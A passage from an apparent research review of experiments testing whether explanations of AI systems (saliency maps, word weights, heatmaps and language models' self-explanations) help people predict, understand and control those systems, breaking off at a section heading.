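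Explanations did not significantly improve the predictions of people who received feedback. The researchers tried three kinds: a bar chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers), a map of the image regions and question words it weighted most, and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most support an output. The explanations did not help people who received no feedback either, so the lack of improvement was probably not because feedback had left people with nothing more to learn.

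The bar charts may have contained too little information. A small neural network trained on the same five confidence levels predicted whether the system would answer correctly with 61% accuracy, barely better than the 58% from always guessing that it would. The Grad-CAM maps seem to have contained more. A program that used the question and the map reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that used the question and features of the photograph. People might therefore have missed something useful in the maps, although the programs learned from far more examples than any person saw. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

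### Highlighted images

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Next to each photograph they saw 12 similar ones with the network's outputs. In three, the network had missed the animal, and in another three it had detected one that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12 examples, but not for the photograph they had to judge.

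People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, and people who didn't predicted 55.1%. That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). A chart of the network's numerical scores made no significant difference.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. The researchers asked which features the network was sensitive to. Among people with maps, 84% of the features named were things a map could highlight, such as parts of the animal, compared with 55% among people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colour. Someone who notices the ears still doesn't know how much the output would change if they were hidden. Maps also can't highlight properties of the whole image, such as brightness or contrast, so they may draw attention away from a real cause of failure.

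Participants overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right 67% of the time when it was right on only 43% of the test photographs. They correctly predicted 79% of its successes, 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give the last two figures as 49% and 44%. These probably describe the people who saw maps, since they fit that group's average. If so, the maps helped people predict the network's mistakes but made almost no difference to predicting its successes. The researchers caution, however, that they did not design the study to compare types of error.

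Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six kinds of map on three sets of images. Their main results come from the 723 of 1,150 participants who passed their checks. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

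In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Maps appeared only on the studied images, which participants could look back at while predicting. Each participant saw one kind of map or none. One group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the network, to test whether any map helps just by making people pay attention. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the groups.

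| Images | No map | Unrelated map | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% | 56% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one other method significantly improved predictions on huskies and wolves. On leaves, SmoothGrad again improved predictions significantly, but Grad-CAM's gain wasn't significant, and Saliency, a basic method, was among the best. No method helped with foxes. The results with unrelated maps provided no evidence that merely seeing a map helps. Colin and colleagues say that unrelated maps made predictions worse, but on leaves, predictions were slightly better with them than with no map.

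The researchers checked whether the maps failed on foxes because they were less faithful. They used a common measure that removes the most highlighted pixels and records how far the network's score falls. Neither faithfulness nor the visual complexity of the maps explained the failure. On the other two sets of images, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

Their preferred explanation is that a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the evidence is snow, a person can easily recognise it once a map highlights the background. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the person still has to work out whether their length, shape or colour matters. Maps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But that correlation comes from only three sets of images, which also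 differed in other ways, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Predicting a text classifier and changing its output

Explanations of text can name the evidence directly, because a highlighted word already has a meaning. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on a network that judged whether film reviews were positive, and on another that used a table of personal facts to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The explanations took these forms:

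- LIME gave weights to a few words or facts.
- Anchor gave a condition under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that ended by changing the output.
- Prototype showed the most similar case from a set that the model had learned.
- Composite combined all four.

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for text and 71% for tables. LIME raised accuracy on tables by 11 points, and Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points. There were no other clear gains.

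Even these two results are modest evidence. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, analysing each method by type of data and again by type of test. If no method helped, about one of these comparisons would still look significant by chance. Some of the other methods may also have worked. Composite, for example, had an estimated gain of 7 points on counterfactual tests, give or take 9. The experiment was too small to distinguish a useful gain like this from none.

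One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict an output. The network had classed a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the output. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network classed it as negative. Participants who relied on Anchor could not foresee this, because its condition no longer applied. They knew that the word was enough to keep the output positive, but not whether it was necessary. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers about this review were correct.

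Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would correctly predict the system's output for the edited case. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. Participants rated Composite among the best, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

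With film reviews, participants can fall back on their own judgement. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a task that people do poorly, telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People are right about 60% of the time, whereas the two systems in the study were right almost 90% of the time. One was a simple model that added up a weight for each word, and the other was built on BERT, an early language model.

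The study had 173 participants. For each review, they predicted whether the system would classify it as fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the output changed, without changing its description of the guest's stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a false complaint about rude staff. The system's output updated as they typed. Some participants saw highlights indicating which words had influenced the output, but only during training. Because Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they learned, the study placed a test review after every two training reviews.

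No explanation significantly improved predictions. This was true even of the simple model, whose highlights showed its actual weights. Editing gave a different picture, as the results for BERT show:

| Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Outputs changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 12% |
| LIME | 56% | 8% |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 14% |
| Weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 61% | 21% |
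| The same weights with a list of cue words | 56% | 32% |

The last two groups saw explanations from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. It agreed with BERT on 88% of a large set of reviews. The cue words were the 20 words that counted most towards each category. Only the group with cue words changed significantly more outputs than people without explanations.

These participants gained some control over the system but did not get better at predicting it. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations without learning how everything combines. Someone who knows that the system treats "family" as a sign of a fake review can delete the word, but she can't tell whether it outweighs all the others. She can also keep trying edits until one works, but people without explanations could do the same, so trial and error can't explain the whole benefit.

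LIME and integrated gradients, another attribution method, explained one review at a time, while the cue words described the system's behaviour across reviews. The result therefore fits the idea that general information helps people build a mental model more than a series of explanations of single cases does. The test is imperfect, because the cue words were shown in addition to highlights, and the groups with and without them had overlapping margins of error.

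### How accurate a heatmap has to be

Colin and colleagues compared existing methods, so the maps they tested differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues varied only faithfulness, which they call correctness. They invented both the data and the AI so that they would know the true cause of every output.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at jagged curves of 200 points. The researchers had added a peak or a valley to a 30-point stretch somewhere in each curve. The AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. Since the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, a person could not easily see which one determined the class.

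A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the highlight was centred on the stretch that determined the output. In the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped that stretch by 85, 70 or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. None of them revealed the answer, because the highlight looked the same for a peak as for a valley.

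Participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 training curves and learned after each whether they were right. They then predicted its decision on 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
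| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

For each drop in correctness, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of .10 or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20. Accuracy clearly fell when correctness dropped from 100% to 70% and from 85% to 70%. When correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, they detected no fall in accuracy and could rule out one of .10 or more.

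The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Mean accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017. Slightly misplaced heatmaps may therefore lead people to make anywhere from zero to three extra mistakes in 20.

The researchers interpret these results as showing a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But people's accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall further. The two steps above that point had similar estimated effects, .066 and .081. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would produce much the same numbers. The experiment shows that large errors in a heatmap reduce people's accuracy, but it doesn't show that people can tolerate small ones.

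The average for fully correct heatmaps combines high scores with scores near chance. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Someone guessing would do this about once in 170 attempts, so nearly all of them must have learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

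After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the peaks and valleys, and 12 of these 14 were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, 9 described something else, such as the general trend of the curve, and 2 reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to match shapes with classes without forming a clear idea of the rule, or they may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words.

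In the 85% group, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them scored .80 or more. Baer and colleagues point out that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, so some of the 17 may not have fully understood the rule. The misplaced highlights could also have misled people who did understand it, because someone who looks for a peak in the highlighted part will go wrong if the highlight is on the neighbouring valley instead.

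A fully correct heatmap narrows down the causes of an output about as well as an explanation of this kind can, because it leaves out most of the curve and keeps the part that mattered. More than half the participants still failed to reach .80, because they also had to discover what about that part mattered. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas, without identifying what about those areas mattered.

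People were also poor judges of what they had learned. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Ratings were consistently, though fairly weakly, related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Hase and Bansal's finding about ratings may therefore depend partly on how faithful their explanations were.

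Every participant saw a heatmap of some kind, so the study can't show whether a badly misplaced heatmap is worse than none.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in ways that could affect how much an explanation helps.

| Study | Explanation visible in the test? | What people saw of the outputs | Could prior knowledge give the answer? | System errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
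| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | In some groups | Feedback in training, for some groups | Partly | About 42% when predicting failures |
| Hase and Bansal | Only in counterfactual tests | Outputs for the examples studied | Yes, for film reviews | 50% |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | On examples only | Outputs for 12 examples per photograph | Yes | 57% |
| Colin and colleagues | On examples only | Outputs for the examples studied | Yes for animals, hardly for leaves | 50% for animals, not controlled for leaves |
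| Arora and colleagues | No | Live outputs while editing | Hardly | About 10%, if the reviews were typical |
| Baer and colleagues | Yes | Feedback in training | No | None |

The best-tested reason for the differences is the system being explained. Colin and colleagues used the same procedure and the same six explanation methods each time, yet the benefit appeared with huskies and leaves but not with foxes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found something similar with explanations of whole systems. In their main experiment, 340 people predicted how a network would classify wines or mushrooms. Weights helped most with wine, where each feature tended to push the output steadily in one direction, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. How well an explanation method works on one system is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work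 on another.

Memory also affects how well people predict, but less consistently. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people had more trouble recalling rules than reading them and so predicted less accurately, but weights did not cause this problem. In the hotel review experiment, people who could see the simple model's weights changed 37% of its outputs, compared with 8% for people without explanations. Once the weights disappeared, the figures were 16% and 15%. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed explanations only in training, only in the test or in both, and none of these arrangements helped. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants failed even with the heatmap in front of them.

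Whether the explanation should stay visible during the test depends on if users will have it in practice. A doctor whose screen always highlights part of a scan needs to know how to read the highlights, so a test that displays them is appropriate. A loan applicant deciding whether to apply has no explanation yet and must rely on any mental model she formed earlier. Participants who did well with Baer and colleagues' heatmaps would probably have done badly on curves without them, even if they knew the rule.

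Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed directly that feedback improves predictions. Feedback may also make explanations look less useful, since explanations have less to add when the comparison group learns a lot from outputs. Arora and colleagues' participants saw the system's output for about 225 versions of the reviews, and explanations did not improve their predictions. But the effect of feedback on explanations' usefulness is conjecture, because none of these studies found that the same explanation helped without feedback and stopped helping with it.

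The effect of participants' prior knowledge is also largely conjecture. Researchers have tried to keep it out by including many system errors, using meaningless curves, or, in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' case, calling mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous. None of them measured its effect by running the same test with and without familiar labels. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models standing in for people can also predict a system's outputs without using the explanations.

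Colin and colleagues found no sign that more faithful maps helped people more, while Baer and colleagues found that large losses of correctness made explanations less helpful. The second result is stronger causal evidence because only the position of the highlight changed. The existing methods that Colin and colleagues compared may have differed too little in faithfulness for it to matter, or other differences between the maps may have hidden its effect. The two groups also measured different things, since Colin and colleagues removed pixels and Baer and colleagues used overlap with a known region. Applying both measures to the same explanations could show whether this explains the disagreement.

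The choice of comparison group could also bias results. Hase and Bansal used a before-and-after design, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows with language models. Participants in this design may improve through practice, so Colin and colleagues used separate groups instead. Practice would make explanations look more helpful than they are, so it can't explain why many of the gains Hase and Bansal reported were small.

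Baer and colleagues' AI never made a mistake, so their experiment can't show whether an explanation helps people foresee a system's errors. The experiment with huskies and wolves provides the best evidence that it can. The network got half of those images wrong, so people could not predict its answers just by recognising the animals. With Grad-CAM, they predicted 82% of its answers correctly, presumably because they had learned to look at the background. The network also got 50% of the images wrong in the test with foxes, but Grad-CAM did not help people predict its answers there.

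## Experiments that elicit users' mental models and test their control

Someone who predicts a system well may still misunderstand how it works, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants showed when they stated their rules. She may also be unable to act on her understanding. For example, a loan applicant could predict every refusal without knowing what to change in her own application. Some researchers therefore ask people what they believe about a system, or give them a task that requires them to act on those beliefs.

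### Ways to find out what people believe

The simplest way to elicit a user's mental model is to ask them to describe how the system works. If researchers know the true rule, they can grade each description against it. Popowski and colleagues asked people how an algorithm ranked social media posts, and graded the answers from 0 (no real match) to 3 (a complete match). Two researchers graded every answer and mostly agreed. Vague answers are harder to judge. One participant thought the ranking "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Almost any ranking could fit that description, because it doesn't say how the features combine.

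A quiz is easier to grade, but it covers only the beliefs that researchers thought to ask about, and people can misread the wording. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed people a video about an AI writing assistant and then asked seven questions, such as whether the assistant filters its suggestions before displaying them. One question included the statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI". People who had watched the more detailed of two videos did worse on this question, although interviews showed that everyone knew they were using an AI system.

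Researchers can also ask people to predict when a system will fail. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier examples. Kelly and colleagues asked people to estimate how accurately an AI agent would answer rounds of 12 trivia questions, and rewarded close estimates. In a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people decided whether an object was defective, and could accept or override an AI system's recommendation. They earned money for correct decisions and paid steep penalties for wrong ones, so they had a reason to learn where the system made mistakes.

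Someone who knows that an AI usually gets 9 questions in 12 right can estimate its score well without knowing which 3 it will miss. But to decide when to override it, she has to recognise the cases where it goes wrong. This is easier if the errors follow a pattern. A loan officer could soon learn that a system misjudges self-employed applicants, but would struggle if it misjudged a few applicants with nothing obvious in common. Popowski and colleagues, citing Bansal's work, advise designers to watch for this problem because a more complex and accurate system may make less coherent errors.

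### Predicting a ranked feed without an explanation

Popowski and colleagues wanted to know which algorithms people can learn to predict just by watching them. Their theory divides this learning into three steps. A person has to notice what the algorithm responds to, form a mental model from it, and apply the model to new cases. The algorithm must meet one condition for each step:

- Available: the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. Likes are available to social media users because every post displays them.
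- Compact: people can think of the concept as one thing. Many people treat likes, views and retweets as a single idea, engagement.
- Aligned: people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A person who disagrees with an algorithm about which posts are toxic will predict it badly, even if she knows that it ranks posts by toxicity.

"Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in most AI research, where it usually concerns human values and goals. According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three conditions, however complex its calculations. Whether it meets them depends partly on the person making the prediction. A doctor may recognise a group of symptoms as one disease where a patient sees a long list. Even a simple algorithm can fail to meet them. If a bank ranked applicants by the share of commas in their letters, the rule would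 be compact and aligned, but hardly anyone would think of it.

To test the theory, the researchers assigned 1,250 people in the United States to one of 25 algorithms, about 50 people to each. Nobody received an explanation. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants studied a feed of 12 political posts from Twitter/X, six that the algorithm had ranked high and six that it had ranked low. They could add more posts, and had to stay on the page for at least a minute.
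2. They practised on ten pairs of new posts, predicting which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each whether they were right.
3. They predicted another 30 pairs without feedback.
4. They described how they thought the algorithm worked.

| Conditions the algorithm met | Examples of what it ranked by | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Likes, recency, severe toxicity, factual style, writing quality | 85% on average, and at least 79.6% for each |
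| All but available | First-person pronouns, commas, mentions of time | Slightly above 60% for time, 60% or less for the others |
| All but compact | Good or bad writing, depending on the number of likes | 60% or less |
| All but aligned | Likes, with some posts' ranks swapped at random | Slightly above 60% for likes, 60% or less for the others |
| One or none | A mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 60% or less |

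Across all the algorithms that failed at least one condition, people averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The amount of computation an algorithm used made little difference to whether people could predict it. For example, they could predict a deep learning model that scored posts for toxicity, but not a program that counted commas.

Meeting one or two conditions did not measurably help. In the researchers' statistical model, the only significant effect came from meeting all three, which multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 6.2 beyond what the conditions contributed individually and in pairs. If this holds elsewhere, it could explain why some experiments with explanations had disappointing results. An explanation that makes a feature easier to notice may not help if the system combines that feature with others in a way people can't understand.

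This experiment strongly supports the theory, but the researchers had to decide themselves which algorithms met each condition. The line between compact and not compact is especially unclear. In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking based on the ratio of likes to views better than the theory allowed. The researchers found that many of these people were relying on other features that happened to agree with the ratio, and accuracy fell in a follow-up when they chose posts without such coincidences. They then left the ratio out of the main experiment, partly because an algorithm with two features was a borderline case. The test would be stricter if someone else classified the algorithms before seeing any predictions.

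The random swaps also made some loss of accuracy inevitable when people predicted the noisy algorithms. And the task was easier than predicting a real feed, because every pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, and all the posts were about politics.

### Finding the concept and applying it

People who gave a completely correct description of the algorithm predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly. Those whose descriptions were a strong match predicted 90%, and those whose descriptions were completely wrong predicted 55%. Applying the right concept was much easier than finding it, since only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that was a strong match or completely correct.

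Of those 133 people, 125 had seen an algorithm that met all three conditions. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of the people who saw such an algorithm found the concept, but with about 50 people per algorithm, the share is closer to half. Only 8 of the roughly 1,000 people who saw the other algorithms found the concept.

Most people who failed to identify the algorithm guessed a familiar one. When the algorithm had nothing to do with engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used likes, views or similar numbers. People also preferred simple ideas, and just over half of all participants described a single feature. More than 50 said they had added features during practice, after a wrong prediction disproved their first idea. Adding features seldom produced a usable model, because people rarely said how the features combined. A vague mixture is hard to disprove, so someone can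 keep believing it despite many wrong predictions.

About 8% of participants, around 100 people, got at least 80% of the pairs right even though their descriptions matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. At most 133 others could have reached 80% with a well-matching description, so at least roughly two in five of the good predictors described the algorithm poorly.

They could do this because the true feature often correlated with another one. In the posts for the algorithm that ranked by likes, ranking by replies would have ordered every pair the same way. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity on 85% of pairs. One participant scored 87% on a complicated ratio of likes, retweets and views by choosing the post with fewer words. Two people predicted the first-person pronoun algorithm almost perfectly because they thought it ranked posts lower if they were 15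 to 17 days old.

Like the clerk who thought the bank favoured its university branch, these people would probably fail if they tried to change the outcome. Asking friends to reply to a post won't move it up if the algorithm counts only likes. Popowski and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest asking people in future experiments to change a post so it ranks higher.

The experiment shows that people can form a good mental model in a few minutes without any explanation if the concept is familiar, so an explanation would add little in those cases. It could help most when a concept is compact and aligned but people are unlikely to think of it. A single sentence saying that the algorithm favours posts with words like "I" and "my" would probably have raised people's performance from near chance to near perfect, because they can already recognise those words. Naming the features would help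 less if the algorithm combined them in a complicated way. The experiment had no groups with explanations, so both predictions still need testing.

### Early studies of control

Researchers linked mental models to control well before language models became common. In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender worked and let them adjust its recommendations. Participants quickly formed sound mental models, and those whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

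This is encouraging, but the people whose mental models improved most may have been more interested or persistent, and would then have had more success with the recommender anyway. Satisfaction can also overstate control, because a listener who expects little from a recommender may be happy after changing one setting.

In 2013, the same group reported on the soundness and completeness of explanations. Soundness is close to what other researchers call faithfulness, and completeness is how much of the system an explanation covers. Completeness seemed to matter more for people's mental models. People also found more complete explanations more worth the effort of reading, which surprised the researchers.

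In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let people correct a text classifier through its explanations. The system showed how it had made each prediction, and the user could explain any necessary correction back to it. Compared with people who used a traditional learning system, participants understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

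Understanding and control improved together here, but the design both showed people why the system had made a mistake and gave them a more direct way to fix it. Suppose a program files an email about a hockey match under the wrong topic because of one word. A user may need only one correction if they can tell the program to ignore that word, but many if they can only relabel emails. To find out how much of the benefit came from understanding, researchers could give everyone the same way to make corrections and show explanations to only half of them.

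Games can also test control. In Kuhl and colleagues' *Alien Zoo*, players try to reach a goal with the help of counterfactual feedback. Reaching the goal is direct evidence of control, but a player could follow each suggestion without learning why it worked. If the feedback stopped for the last few rounds, players who had learned the rule would continue to do well, and the others would have to guess.

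### Catching a writing assistant's mistakes

Rismani and colleagues tested whether people who know more about how a system works are better at catching its errors. Their 48 participants had little experience with AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the letter, and the researchers had arranged for two of every five to contain a spelling or grammar mistake. Participants could also type instructions to steer the suggestions.

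Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, while the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. A quiz confirmed that the second group knew more about how the assistant worked. The researchers expected this group to steer the assistant more deliberately, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

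None of this happened. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how many instructions they gave. The group that watched the longer video wrote letters with more errors per word and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The letters were otherwise about equally good.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who understood the assistant better may have trusted it too much. These participants did rate it easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several ratings. The longer video also explained that the system filters suggestions before showing them, which some viewers may have taken to mean that someone had checked the spelling.

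There are several reasons to doubt that the knowledge itself did harm. In the group with the shorter video, 67% were native speakers of English, compared with 42% in the other group. This difference could easily have affected the error count for the letters, which included people's own mistakes. Native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but an experiment with 48 people could miss a moderate effect, and this check did not cover errors in the finished letters. In a pilot study with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted after the shorter description and 11% of those accepted after the longer one.

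The lack of any benefit is easier to explain. To catch a spelling mistake, a person needs to know how to spell and to read the suggestion carefully, but doesn't need to know how a language model generates text. Most participants said they had noticed the errors. Some fixed them after accepting a suggestion, while others avoided faulty suggestions altogether. Teaching participants which mistakes to expect might have helped more than teaching them how the assistant worked.

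Both groups reported a similarly strong sense of control. When participants explained why, they mostly talked about the interface. They liked deciding when to ask for suggestions and whether to use them. Their sense of control was partly justified, since they could reject any suggestion they disliked, but it didn't guarantee that they would notice every error.

### Choosing which translations to check

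In Han and colleagues' experiment, people had to decide when a speech translation system needed help. They listened to short French passages and read the system's English translation of each sentence. A second AI system would then use the translation to answer a multiple-choice question. Participants could send any sentence to a professional translator first, but they lost points for doing so.

The second system always answered correctly from a perfect translation, so a wrong answer meant that the participant had missed an important error. A wrong answer lost 6 points. A correct answer earned

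12 × (1 − sentences sent to the translator / sentences in the passage)

Participants worked through 16 passages, 11 of which contained an error that would cause a wrong answer. Someone who never asked for help would get 5 questions right and finish with −6 points. Someone who sent every sentence to the translator would get all 16 right and finish with 0. If each passage had four sentences and at most one important error, a perfect player would earn 159 points.

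The 45 participants formed three equal groups. One saw no explanation, another saw the system's transcription of the French, and the third saw highlights on parts of the translation that a separate program had identified as wrong.

| Explanation | Average score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.87 | 64.6% |
| Transcription | 49.80 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.53 | 70.0% |

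Participants gave the most correct answers but got the lowest scores when errors were highlighted. They often sent a sentence to the translator just because part of it was highlighted. This caught more of the important errors, but they also lowered their scores by fixing errors that didn't matter. The highlights marked errors, but participants still had to work out whether each one affected the question. Whether highlights improved people's control therefore depends on how burdensome checking is. The extra checks might be worthwhile in a hospital, where a missed error could do serious harm.

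Transcriptions led to a slightly higher average score than no explanation, but the effect varied with how well people knew French. People with intermediate French averaged 57 points with transcriptions and 30 without. Fluent speakers averaged 54 with transcriptions and 71 without, perhaps because they read the text instead of listening carefully. Each of these four averages comes from only five or six people, so a larger experiment should check both differences.

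Han and colleagues treat a rising score as a sign of an improving mental model. Participants tended to score higher as they went on, except those with only basic French, who sent more sentences to the translator to avoid losing points. People learned fastest to recognise unnatural or incomplete translations and errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They had the most trouble learning that the system was worse at sport than at science, although they knew every passage would be about one of the two. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, topic was probably not an available concept.

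Scores in this game also depend on abilities other than a good mental model. A fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing anything about the system's usual mistakes, which may be why fluent speakers scored highest without explanations. Players also had to learn when checking was worthwhile. Suppose one sentence out of four looks doubtful and the others are fine. Sending it to the translator guarantees 9 points. Leaving it alone earns 12 points if it is good enough and loses 6 if it isn't, so a player should leave it alone only if she is more than 83% sure it is good enough. Two people with the same mental model could get different scores because one was more cautious.

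People who are good at French might spot a system's translation errors without having learned anything about the system. To test whether they have, researchers could ask them to predict which sentences the system would mistranslate before they see the translations.

### When knowing how a system works helps people control it

Safety researchers have often found that operators need to understand their machines. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate it. A driver benefits from knowing in advance that the system may fail to brake because she has to act before a collision, whereas a writer can delete a faulty sentence after it appears on the screen.

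With the music recommender, by contrast, a listener can tell that she dislikes a song without understanding the system, but she has to know what to adjust to get better recommendations. The participants who edited hotel reviews similarly had to know what to change, and a list of cue words helped them change the classifier's output even though it didn't help them predict that output.

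## Tests of language models' explanations, with people and with models as predictors

Most of the explanations in the experiments so far came from a separate method, such as Grad-CAM, or from the researchers. A language model can also explain its own answers. Unlike a heatmap, its explanation can state a general principle, which a user might apply to questions the model has not answered yet. The model may then contradict that principle when it answers them.

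### Taking an explanation at its word

In one test, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often such expectations turn out to be right. Their test had four steps:

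1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. It either reasons step by step before answering (a chain of thought) or justifies the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions that the explanation seems likely to settle.
3. People decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each related question. The researchers drop the questions for which it implies none.
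4. The first model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

Precision is the share of the questions settled by an explanation that the model answers as expected. If an explanation settles six out of ten questions and the model answers five of those six as expected, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the settled questions. "Humans do not consume meat" settles more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general, although it is false. Precision alone would favour very narrow explanations. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two measures.

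The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned step by step and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5's had a precision of 77% either way. A person who relied on GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers to related questions would therefore have been wrong roughly one time in six.

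These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the same answers without them. Participants also had to judge what an explanation implied rather than guess what the model would do, a rule Chen and colleagues chose because people disagreed about how broadly to apply an explanation. After reading that monkeys don't outlive humans because their average lifespan is shorter, some people thought this answered whether turtles can outlive sharks, and others didn't. Precision therefore measures how safely a reader can take an explanation literally. An experienced user who had learned when to distrust GPT-4 might predict its answers better.

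Other people rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Among four explanations for the same question, the more plausible ones were hardly any more precise, with a correlation of about .02. Raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at about .38, so disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain the result. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people approve of. Chen and colleagues warn that this may make explanations more convincing without giving users better mental models.

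Precision is harder to define when a model writes a whole text. Suppose a model explains that it keeps the names of people and places in its summaries. A participant could write a summary of a new article that includes every name and still not match the model's summary, because many summaries fit the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggested mixing the model's real summary with fakes that leave out the names, and asking people to pick the real one. Limpijankit and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. A year later, other researchers still described free-text generation as an open problem for such measures.

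### What 28 people gained

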